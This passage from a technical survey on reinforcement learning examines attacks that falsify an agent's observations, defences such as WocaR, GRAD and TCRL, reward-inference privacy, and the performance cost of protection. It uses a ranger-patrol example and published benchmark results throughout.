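$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,R_{\max}\,\max_{s,\hat s}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size. TV is the total variation distance, here between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at an allowed false reading. For the ranger patrol, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a top reward of 3, everything in front of the TV comes to 546. An attacker can take at most 20 from a patrol that always goes to site 3, by cutting its return from 30 to 10. The bound is therefore informative only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than about 0.04.

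Still, the bound identifies a quantity worth keeping small, which is the largest change in the agent's behaviour that any allowed false reading could cause. The defence penalises the agent for this change during training. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, an undefended agent earned a reward of 884 under the strongest attack tried, while an agent trained with the penalty earned 6,074. Attacking the agent during training without the penalty often made it perform worse. On a hopping robot, an agent attacked on half of its training steps earned 174 even when nobody attacked it afterwards, compared with 3,168 for an agent trained normally.

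A smooth policy can still be fragile. If the patrol's usual route runs along a cliff, even a slight change of direction may be fatal. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without any neural network, in which an agent crosses a grid containing traps. An attacker can repeatedly send the agent into a trap by shifting its reported position by one cell.

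They also show that finding the most damaging attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. This attacker doesn't need access to the inside of the agent's networks, but it has to run the agent many times and observe its rewards. In the defence, the agent and the attacker take turns to train, and the agent can also use a memory of past readings to help work out where it really is.

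On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an undefended agent earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack. The snooping attack by Inkawhich and colleagues reduced this to 3,668. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk away from its goal. Against the strongest of six kinds of attack, an agent with the smoothness penalty earned 2,511, one with a memory and alternating training earned 716, and one that combined all three earned 3,765.

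### Worst cases without an attacker

Training an attacker alongside the agent is expensive. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this with WocaR, a method that estimates how badly the agent could do without building an attacker. For each state, it works out the set $\Omega(s)$ of actions that some allowed false reading would make the agent take. It then assumes that the worst of those actions happens at every future step:

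$$\underline Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Suppose false reports can turn the patrol from site 3 to site 2, but not to site 1. If the patrol goes to site 3 today, the estimate is 3 for today plus 0.9 × 20 for a future spent at site 2, or 21. Without an attacker, the value would be 30. For a neural network, WocaR can't compute exactly which actions an attacker could cause, so it uses a larger set that is sure to contain them all. If that set included site 1, the estimate would drop to 12. An exact calculation with the larger set can give an estimate that is too low, but never one that is too high, although the network that WocaR trains only approximates this calculation.

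WocaR trains the agent to raise this estimate along with its ordinary return. It also applies a smoothness penalty, with more weight on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. In the video game BankHeist, the WocaR agent scored 754 under the strongest attack, compared with 489 for the 2020 smoothness method and 102 for an undefended agent. On a walking robot, its worst-case return was 20% higher than that of the best method with a trained attacker, and it used about half the training data and time.

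### Defending a safety limit

When an agent also has a safety limit, protecting its reward may not be enough. In the patrol example where each visit to site 3 carries a safety cost of 1, the agent splits its days between sites 2 and 3 and earns 2.5 a day. An attacker who wants to lower its reward sends it to site 1, where it earns 1 and incurs no safety cost. One who wants it to break the limit sends it to site 3 every day. This doubles the safety cost but raises the reward to 3, so an owner who monitors only the reward would see an improvement.

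In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Such a policy always breaks the safety limit, because otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. They built one attacker that maximises the safety cost and another that maximises the reward. Both need the agent's policy network. The first also uses a network that predicts future cost, and the second uses one that predicts future reward. For a running Ant, the maximum-reward attack caused nearly twice as much safety cost as the maximum-cost attack (121 against 66).

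Their defence trains the agent on runs under one of these attacks and gradually increases the size of the falsifications. In a task where a simulated car drives between two boundaries, the maximum-cost attack raised an undefended agent's cost to 184. The cost was 13.8 with a smoothness penalty and zero with adversarial training. When the car drove in a circle, the smoothness penalty raised the cost from the undefended agent's 39 to 126, while adversarial training lowered it to 1.4.

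Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within its cost limit against the strongest maximum-cost attacker also does so against any other attacker with the same size limit. In practice, training only approximates that strongest attacker. Liu and colleagues also bound the expected cost under attack, and this bound increases with the size of the falsifications and with how sharply the policy responds to them.

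### Game-theoretic training

An agent that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that attacker. In 2023, Liang and colleagues defined temporally coupled attacks and proposed GRAD, a defence that keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers. Each new agent trains against a mixture of the attackers so far, and each new attacker trains against a mixture of the agents. GRAD aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.

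In Liang and colleagues' tests with temporally coupled falsifications of the robots' readings, GRAD earned 45% more reward on average than the best earlier defence. They prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in games with a fixed length and a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof doesn't cover the robots in the tests, which choose from a continuous range of actions. To evaluate each finished agent, they trained new attackers against it from scratch, which makes it less likely that an agent looked robust only because the attack was suited to a different agent.

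### Work since 2025

Some newer defences try to correct a false observation before the agent acts on it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two that use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. One, DMBP, reconstructs the true state. The other generates a set of states the agent might be in and trains the agent to plan pessimistically across them.

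Adversarial training also depends on choosing the right strength of attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of false readings build up over a run. Attacks that are too strong may make the task impossible and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak don't make it robust.

Other researchers look for certificates, mathematical guarantees about how well a policy will perform under attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends these guarantees to agents whose objective accounts for risk as well as average return.

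Researchers have also studied attacks on teams of agents. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) assume an attacker who knows the whole state and the agents' algorithms but can falsify the observations of only a few agents. The attacker first picks harmful actions for those agents, taking into account the best response the rest of the team could make, and then searches for false observations that would produce those actions.

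Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the added safety cost that grows quadratically with the number of compromised agents but linearly with the size of the falsifications. Doubling the number of compromised agents could therefore do more harm than doubling the size of the falsifications. They also argue that shared safety rules make agents more predictable and so easier to target. This is a problem for reward-side defences too, since an observer who knows the safety limit an agent keeps to can use it to help infer the agent's reward.

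### Which attacks need the rewards

Keeping the reward function secret would hinder some of these attackers but not others. The table includes Zhang and colleagues' 2020 maximum action difference attack, which picks the false reading that most changes the agent's action probabilities, and the temporally coupled attack that Xu and colleagues used to test TCRL.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Needs reward information? |
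|---|---|---|
| Maximum action difference | The policy network | No |
| Learned attacker | Many trial runs of the agent | Yes |
| Maximum cost | The policy network and predictions of future cost | No |
| Maximum reward | The policy network and predictions of future reward | Yes |
| Temporally coupled (TCRL test) | The policy network and both kinds of prediction | Yes |

An attacker who has inferred the reward function could train its own predictor of future reward and use the maximum-reward attack. This is probably the clearest way reward inference could make an observation attack stronger. But the attacker may not need the owner's exact rewards. A reasonable substitute might be enough, as in Fan and colleagues' attack from demonstrations, and an attacker who only wants to cause accidents can use the maximum-cost attack instead.

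### The TCRL experiment

Besides its reward limits, TCRL estimates the worst safety cost that false observations could cause. Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on four tasks where a simulated ball or car either follows a circular path around a hazard or runs fast between two boundaries. Entering the hazard, crossing a boundary or speeding adds to the safety cost.

The experiments compared TCRL with three other agents: one with no defence, one trained with random noise in its observations, and one trained against the maximum-cost attacker, following Liu and colleagues. Each agent faced random noise, the maximum action difference attack, the maximum-cost attack and the temporally coupled attack, all with the same limit on perturbation size. The results are averages over 10 random seeds and 50 episodes.

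Under the temporally coupled attack, TCRL had the highest reward and the lowest safety cost in all four tasks. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Task | No defence | Random noise | Adversarial training | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 631, 75.44 | 600, 72.80 | 522, 25.32 | 709, 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 1,058, 241.54 | 1,044, 140.37 | 962, 29.32 | 1,155, 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 151, 2.72 | 150, 38.42 | 116, 2.80 | 177, 2.38 |
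| Car-Run | 684, 30.78 | 670, 34.52 | 598, 0.36 | 900, 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues report that TCRL cuts the safety cost by up to 190.77 times, based on the comparison with the random-noise agent in Car-Run. Adversarial training is a more demanding comparison, and its safety cost was between 1.2 and 19 times TCRL's. In Car-Circle, TCRL's safety cost was barely lower than the undefended agent's, and the difference is well within the spread of the results.

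The order reverses under the maximum-cost attack, where adversarial training had a lower cost than TCRL in every task. The costs were 8.58 versus 15.56 in Ball-Circle, 4.58 versus 6.62 in Ball-Run, 2.74 versus 7.58 in Car-Circle and 0.44 versus 0.72 in Car-Run. Xu and colleagues point out that the adversarially trained agent had trained against exactly this attacker. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that TCRL is safer only against some attacks.

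### A weak worst case

Xu and colleagues' temporally coupled attack was not the worst case for TCRL itself, although they call it that. The table gives TCRL's reward and cost under different attacks.

| Task | No attack | Maximum action difference | Maximum cost | Temporally coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669, 0 | 596, 0 | 754, 15.56 | 709, 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 1,032, 0 | 971, 0 | 1,155, 6.62 | 1,155, 1.56 |
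| Car-Circle | 161, 0 | 159, 0 | 178, 7.58 | 177, 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 760, 0 | 684, 0 | 862, 0.72 | 900, 0.18 |

In every task, the maximum action difference attack left TCRL with less reward than the temporally coupled attack did, and the maximum-cost attack caused more safety cost. The temporally coupled attack raised TCRL's reward by 6% to 18%. The increase in Ball-Circle could be chance, because rewards there vary a lot between runs, but the increase of 140 in Car-Run is real, because rewards there hardly vary.

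Part of the trouble may be that the attacker has two aims that conflict. At each step, it looks for the action with the lowest value of

$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the agent's own estimates of future reward and future cost, and $\lambda$ is less than 1. For the patrol with a risky site 3, today's choice gives scores of 1, 2 and $3-\lambda$ for the three sites. Site 1 always has the lowest score, so this attacker would send the patrol to the one place where it earns least but runs no risk. It would choose site 3 only if $\lambda$ were above 2.

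That might explain the low safety costs, but it makes the higher rewards more puzzling. Xu and colleagues attribute them to TCRL's caution. Without an attack, TCRL gives up some reward to stay safe, and they argue that this caution helps it under attack. This could explain why the reward doesn't fall, but not why it rises.

A more complete explanation is that a cautious agent stays well within its safety limits. If a car normally drives far below the speed limit, a false reading that makes it speed up will increase its reward before it causes any violation. This fits Liu and colleagues' results on their version of the car-running task, where the maximum-cost attack raised the adversarially trained agent's reward from 506 to 553 while its safety cost stayed at zero.

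Unlike Liu and colleagues' attacker, Xu and colleagues' attacker was trying to lower the reward, but it may have had poor guidance. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues warned that attacks based on an agent's value estimates fail when those estimates are inaccurate or too sensitive to small changes in the input. TCRL's estimates might be especially misleading for actions that the agent seldom takes. Xu and colleagues don't report how accurate the estimates are, so this remains a guess. Training a new attacker against the finished TCRL agent, as Liang and colleagues did with GRAD, would be a better test of whether TCRL is robust or the attack is weak.

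### What each part of TCRL contributes

Xu and colleagues also trained one version of TCRL without the two reward limits and another without the worst-case cost estimate. These are the rewards and costs under the temporally coupled attack.

| Task | Full TCRL | Without the reward limits | Without the cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 709, 3.84 | 588, 0.00 | 699, 17.54 |
| Ball-Run | 1,155, 1.56 | 1,066, 2.73 | 1,169, 27.60 |
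| Car-Circle | 177, 2.38 | 126, 2.46 | 164, 4.75 |
| Car-Run | 900, 0.18 | 745, 0.00 | 862, 20.52 |

Removing the reward limits lowered the reward by 51 to 155 points. It also reduced the safety cost to zero in Ball-Circle and Car-Run, but raised it slightly in the other two tasks. The limits therefore seem to help the agent earn more, though they sometimes make it slightly less safe. The experiment removed both limits at once, so it can't show whether the autocorrelation limit, the entropy limit or the combination caused these changes.

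Most of TCRL's safety comes from its observation-side part, the cost estimate. Without the reward limits, TCRL still had a higher reward and a lower cost than adversarial training in all four tasks. Without the cost estimate, its cost rose in every task, from 0.18 to 20.52 in Car-Run.

The cost estimate is essentially WocaR's formula with cost in place of reward and a maximum in place of the minimum, since the worst case is now the highest cost. But Xu and colleagues' formula for training the network has a minimum. Suppose false reports can send the patrol to site 2 or site 3, and only site 3 has a cost. The estimated cost of going to site 3 today is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 with a maximum but only 1 with a minimum, as if the attacker would keep the patrol safe from tomorrow onwards. The estimate clearly helped in the experiments, so the minimum may be a misprint.

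The estimate also doesn't account for how one falsification limits the next. This is harmless in principle, because a temporally coupled attacker has fewer options than one who can choose each falsification freely, so a worst case for the freer attacker covers both. But the WocaR agents in Liang and colleagues' tests still tended to fall over under temporally coupled attacks. A correct lower bound on the return doesn't guarantee a high return if the bound is low or the network estimates it badly.

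None of these results show whether TCRL hides its reward function, since the attacker already has the agent's value estimates, and Xu and colleagues don't report how well an observer could recover the rewards. The ablation doesn't settle this either, because it includes no results without an attack. The reward limits might protect the agent's reward from the attacker, or they might simply help the agent earn more under any conditions.

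A direct test would give an observer the states, actions and rewards from agents trained with and without the limits. The observer would estimate each agent's reward function, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the true function using a measure such as EPIC or STARC. They could then build an attacker from each estimate and see whether the limits weakened the attack.

### Comparison by threat

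The two kinds of defence protect different things, and so do their guarantees.

| What the adversary does | What the defence protects | Defence | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers rewards from behaviour | The reward function | Noise added before planning | Differential privacy for small changes in the rewards |
| Infers rewards from behaviour | The reward function | Max Misinformation | A reward floor, but no guarantee of secrecy |
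| Predicts the next action | The outcome of a random choice | Random actions | A reward floor and a limit on correct guesses |
| Models rewards from past rewards | The reward function | TCRL's reward limits | None |
| Falsifies readings to lower the reward | The return | Smoothness penalty | A limit on the lost return |
| Falsifies readings to lower the reward | The return | WocaR | A lower bound on the worst-case return, if the estimate is exact |
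| Falsifies readings to break a safety limit | The safety limit | Adversarial training | A limit on the expected cost |
| Makes temporally coupled falsifications | The return | GRAD | An approximate equilibrium in finite games |

An agent can be well protected against false observations but poorly protected against reward inference, or the reverse. A patrol that goes to site 3 every day, regardless of the reports it receives, is immune to false reports but shows every observer which site is best. A patrol planned from very noisy rewards may keep the true ranking of the sites private but still turn back at the first false report of a flood.

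Neither kind of defence is designed to counter reward poisoning. The observation defences discussed here protect an agent from false observations after training. If the agent had learned from poisoned rewards, they would help it keep pursuing the wrong goal despite false observations.

### Combining the defences

An owner can use both kinds of defence, and their benefits can overlap for random actions. Suppose the herd moves between two areas, so that the three sites are worth either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. Each morning, the patrol receives a report of which list applies and chooses a site by the softmax rule. If the report is false, the patrol uses the wrong list.

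| Weight on reward, $\eta$ | TV between the two policies | Reward with a true report | Reward with a false report | Poacher identifies the list from one visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.87 | 57% |

The distance between the two policies determines both the harm from a false report and the poacher's chance of guessing correctly. The more random patrol therefore loses less to false reports and reveals less per visit, though it earns less when the reports are true. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that when an attacker falsifies the agent's observations, some random policies can do better than any deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process.

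In principle, noise is also easy to combine with robust training. The park could add noise to its rewards once and then apply WocaR to the noisy version. The privacy guarantee would still hold, because no later calculation would use the true rewards. But WocaR's lower bound would then apply to the noisy rewards, so the patrol might become very good at resisting false reports that would divert it from site 1, which is actually the worst site. The park would also have to check that its safety costs didn't reveal the true rewards. If only the richest site were dangerous, training on the true costs could reveal which site it was.

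Misleading actions are harder to combine with observation-side defences because both use up the limited amount of reward that the agent can give up. For example, the misleading patrol with a floor of 2.5 a day spends 75% of its days at site 3 and 25% at site 1. If an attacker diverts one in five of its trips from site 3 to site 1, its average daily reward falls to 2.2. To still average 2.5 under this attack, the patrol would have to plan to spend about 94% of its days at site 3 and 6% at site 1. The poacher would then see a planned decoy visit about once every 16 days instead of once every four, so the false ranking of sites 1 and 2 would take much longer to establish.

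## What protection costs in learned performance

A patrol that spends a quarter of its days at the worst site to mislead poachers gives up a sixth of its reward. Some changes to a reward function don't reduce performance, but they hide very little.

### Changes that cost nothing

Positive scaling and potential-based shaping keep all policies in the same order, so an agent that only maximises reward has the same best policy as before. For the same reason, they hide nothing from an observer who sees only behaviour. But if the agent also maximises entropy, multiplying its rewards by 10 without changing the weight on entropy makes it much less random and its preferences easier to see.

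Shaping also changes the reward log. In the northern camp example, this misleads a poacher who reads the log one entry at a time, but not one who compares whole trips. Shaping therefore protects against careless readers with little loss of performance. It may still slow trial-and-error learning, because a badly chosen potential can draw the agent to the wrong places at first.

### A limit on the loss from altered rewards

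Other changes to the rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the owner trains the agent on $r'$ instead of the true reward function $r$, and no entry differs by more than $D$. Then any policy's return under $r'$ differs from its return under $r$ by at most

$$D + \gamma D + \gamma^2 D + \cdots = \frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for $r$ and $\pi'$ the best for $r'$. Switching from $r$ to $r'$ lowers the return of $\pi^*$ by at most $D/(1-\gamma)$. Under $r'$, $\pi'$ earns at least as much as $\pi^*$. Switching back to $r$ lowers the return of $\pi'$ by at most $D/(1-\gamma)$ again. Writing $V_r$ for the return under the true rewards, this gives

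$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi') \le \frac{2D}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $D = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 1, or about 3% of the patrol's best return of 30. The loss can reach this bound. If two sites are worth 3 and 2.9 and the owner changes both to 2.95, the agent has no reason to prefer the better one. If it settles on the other, it loses 0.1 a day, for a discounted total of 1.

With sites worth 1, 2 and 3, the patrol would lose no reward at $D = 0.05$, because the ranking of sites 2 and 3 can't change until $D$ reaches 0.5. But the patrol would still go to site 3 every day. If an agent always takes the best action, an alteration too small to reduce its reward is also too small to hide which action is best.

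The limit can also greatly overstate the loss. In the camp example, shaping changes some rewards by 10, so the limit is 200, but the true loss is zero.

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so no fixed $D$ covers it. Benvenuti and colleagues instead bound the expected size of the largest error, as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. The multiple grows roughly with the square root of the number of state-action pairs and is 1.65 for the three sites. Setting $\epsilon = 1$, $b = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ gives noise with a standard deviation of 2.52, so the expected largest error is at most 4.2. Using 4.2 for $D$ gives an upper bound of 83 on the expected loss, which is too loose to be useful because the patrol can't lose more than 20. Its actual average loss is about 7.

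Benvenuti and colleagues also rearrange the formula so that an owner can choose $\epsilon$ from the largest expected error they will accept. For the formula to guarantee an expected error of at most 0.05 on the three sites, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 620. They give 0.1 to 10 as the typical range. A patrol this small can't have both a tight worst-case limit of this kind and a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the park would have to base its plans on the average loss.

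### Lasting distortion and fresh noise

If the park draws its noise once and plans from the result, it introduces a permanent distortion, which statisticians call bias. More training brings the patrol closer to the best policy for the noisy rewards, which may be a poor policy for the true ones. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2.52, site 3 looks better than site 2 only 61% of the time, however long the patrol trains.

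Suppose the park instead adds new noise to every reward the patrol receives, with the same standard deviation and a mean of zero. The average rewards at the three sites are still 1, 2 and 3, so the best policy doesn't change, but the patrol needs more experience to find it. After $n$ visits to each of two sites, the noise in the difference between their average rewards has a standard deviation of $2.52\sqrt{2/n}$.

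| Visits to each site | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that site 3 looks better than site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.56 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.13 | 81% |
| 51 | 0.50 | 98% |

Without noise, one visit to each site would be enough. The number of visits needed also depends heavily on the gap between the rewards. If the rewards were only 0.1 apart, the patrol would need about 5,100 visits to each site to reach 98%.

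An agent that compares the returns from whole runs learns even more slowly, because the noise from every step accumulates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 5.8. The patrol's return is 30 if it goes to site 3 every day, and 29 if it goes to site 2 today and site 3 every day after that. Telling these two plans apart with the same confidence takes about 270 runs of each.

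Fresh noise reduces learned performance less in the long run than a permanent distortion does, but it also protects less. A poacher who logs the patrol's visits and rewards can average out the noise just as the patrol does. Once the patrol has learned its task, its behaviour reveals the true best site to any observer. A permanent distortion continues to mislead the poacher because it also continues to mislead the patrol. Wang and Hegde's functional noise, which their algorithm redraws at set intervals, falls between the two.

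### Objectives that depend on the past

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. In TCRL, Xu and colleagues limit the autocorrelation and entropy change in a window of past rewards, so whether an action is acceptable also depends on the agent's recent rewards. For example, a visit to site 1 raises the entropy of a five-day window from 0.50 to 0.95 after rewards of 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, but leaves it unchanged after rewards of 1, 2, 3, 3, 2.

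TCRL's policy network chooses actions from the current state alone, so it may miss the best policy. Suppose each visit to site 3 has a safety cost of 1, with an average limit of 0.5 a day, and the entropy of the last seven rewards must never change. The patrol's state is the same every morning, so without a memory it has to use the same probabilities every day. Choosing randomly between sites 2 and 3 would keep changing the entropy, so the patrol must always go to the same site. The safety limit rules out site 3, so the highest reward it can earn is 2 a day.

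A patrol that remembers where it went yesterday can alternate between sites 2 and 3. Any seven days then contain four visits to one and three to the other, so the entropy stays constant and the patrol earns 2.5 a day. (Strict alternation would break a tight autocorrelation limit, but a less regular weekly schedule could satisfy both limits.)

The usual remedy is to make the recent rewards part of the state. With three possible rewards and a seven-day window, this turns the patrol's one state into 2,187. The autocorrelation limit is harder to handle because Xu and colleagues define the correlation as an average over many runs rather than a sum of penalties for each step, so a longer state doesn't by itself turn the problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The performance loss may be small in their robot tasks, where the state probably includes the robot's speed and therefore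 gives some information about its recent rewards.

Intentional randomisation and Max Misinformation don't have this problem. Their objectives depend only on the occupancy measure, and a policy without memory can produce any occupancy measure that a policy with memory can.

An extra constraint only removes policies from the agent's choice, so even with a perfect memory, an exact optimiser finds either the same reward or a lower one. The constraint may also leave no policy that meets every requirement. For example, a patrol that must visit sites 2 and 3 equally often earns at most 2.5 a day, so it cannot also meet a minimum of 2.6. Kim and colleagues recognise this risk in equivocal deception, where they first require equal visits to real goals and decoys. They then replace the requirement with a penalty, which always leaves a solution and lets the owner adjust the strength of the deception.

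Actual training is not exact, though, so a constraint can increase the reward an agent earns by steering it away from a poor solution it would otherwise have settled on. TCRL's better results under attack with its reward limits are therefore compatible with this argument.

### TCRL without an attack

Xu and colleagues also tested their agents on unfalsified observations. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost, and the last column compares TCRL's reward with the undefended agent's.

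| Task | No defence | Random noise | Adversarial training | TCRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808, 7.78 | 764, 1.43 | 559, 0.82 | 669, 0 | −17% |
| Ball-Run | 1,132, 4.55 | 1,120, 0 | 1,008, 0 | 1,032, 0 | −9% |
| Car-Circle | 175, 0.18 | 156, 0.48 | 154, 3.70 | 161, 0 | −8% |
| Car-Run | 814, 0 | 818, 0 | 762, 0 | 760, 0 | −7% |

The losses are clear in the two Run tasks but less certain in the Circle tasks. In Ball-Circle, the standard deviations are 184 for the undefended agent and 207 for TCRL. If these figures describe the variation between the ten training seeds, the loss of 138 is only about 1.6 standard errors.

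TCRL gave up some of the reward to act more safely, since the undefended agent incurred a safety cost in three of the tasks and TCRL in none. Safety doesn't explain the loss in the Run tasks, where the agent trained with random noise also had no safety cost and TCRL earned 7% to 8% less than that agent. TCRL lost this reward because it was trained to withstand an attack that didn't occur.

TCRL earned more reward than adversarial training in three tasks and almost the same in Car-Run. Its largest lead, 20% in Ball-Circle, is about one standard error on the same assumption, so the two methods seem to reduce performance by about the same amount.

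It is unclear how much of TCRL's loss in reward comes from its reward limits, because Xu and colleagues tested versions without some of its parts only under attack. The constraint on worst-case safety cost is probably responsible for much of the loss, since it makes the agent behave as if the most dangerous false reading could arrive at any moment. Adversarial training, which has no reward limits, also lost a similar amount of reward. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one agent with only the reward limits and another with only the cost constraint, then test both without an attack.

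### Setting the trade-off

An owner may know how much reward they can give up, or how much they need to hide. The defences differ in which of these the owner can set directly. The performance losses below come from the patrol and, in the last row, the radar with two targets.

| Control | What it fixes | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward floor, $E_{\min}$ | The least expected reward | At most 17% with a floor of 2.5 |
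| Privacy parameter, $\epsilon$ | How well noise hides a small change in the rewards | 23% on average at $\epsilon = 1$, but 67% if the noise favours site 1 |
| Deception weight, $\beta$ | A limit on the share of reward lost | None just below 0.05 and 33% just above it |
| Correlation threshold, $\epsilon_{\text{corr}}$ | The autocorrelation score | Unknown |
| Masking coefficient, $m$ | How much of the margin in the adversary's test to remove | At most 2% to halve the margin, 6% to remove it |

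Chirra and colleagues favour a reward floor because it is in the same units as the owner's reward. For Max Misinformation, useful floors range from what the agent would earn by pursuing only the anti-reward up to the maximum reward. For the patrol, that range is 1 to 3. For random actions, the patrol's range is 2 to 3, because wandering at random already earns 2.

Finding a policy that meets the floor on the agent's return takes extra training, because the algorithm has to search for the right Lagrange multiplier. Binary search does this quickly in small problems. For large ones, Chirra and colleagues suggest adjusting the multiplier after a few training steps instead of waiting for each policy to converge. An inaccurate estimate of the return can then leave the policy below the floor.

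With differential privacy, the owner chooses the level of protection and then has to work out the resulting loss in performance. That loss depends on the reward function, so the 5% loss that Benvenuti and colleagues found on their grid at $\epsilon = 1.3$ doesn't predict the loss on another task. The owner can calculate the loss before the agent runs, and the computation this takes grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. Planning from noisy rewards takes hardly any longer than planning from the true ones, and it required 0.016% more computation in the same grid test.

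Benvenuti and colleagues also show how an owner can protect only part of a run. They simulated a vehicle that follows waypoints chosen from noisy rewards until it is within 80 km of its target, then heads straight there. Without noise, an observer who extrapolated the vehicle's path identified the target from 101.5 km away. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the observer identified the target. Even at $\epsilon = 4$, the observer on average didn't identify the target until after the vehicle had started heading straight for it.

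The guarantee on how much reward agents keep at a given deception weight $\beta$ can be very cautious. In Kim and colleagues' network with two real agents and three decoys, the formula guarantees at least 80% of the honest reward under diversionary deception only when $\beta$ is at most 0.243. At 0.2, the adversary still picked a real agent in about a third of runs. At 0.4 it never did, and the agents kept 99% of their reward, although the formula guaranteed only about 67%. An owner who relied on the 80% guarantee would therefore have set $\beta$ too low. The scale of $\beta$ also differs between kinds of deception. For equivocal deception with one real agent and two target decoys, the same 80% guarantee allows values up to about 240.

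The masking coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, doesn't by itself determine how much performance the radar loses. The solver in Krishnamurthy's method may find only a locally best solution, so the radar may reach the chosen degree of masking but give up more performance than necessary.

The correlation threshold is the least useful guide for an owner, because it determines neither the reward an agent earns nor what an observer can learn. Xu and colleagues don't compare different thresholds, so an owner would have to train an agent at each one and measure both its return and how well an observer recovers its rewards. A low score can also come with no loss of reward and no protection, as with the softmax patrol, which meets any threshold without changing its behaviour.
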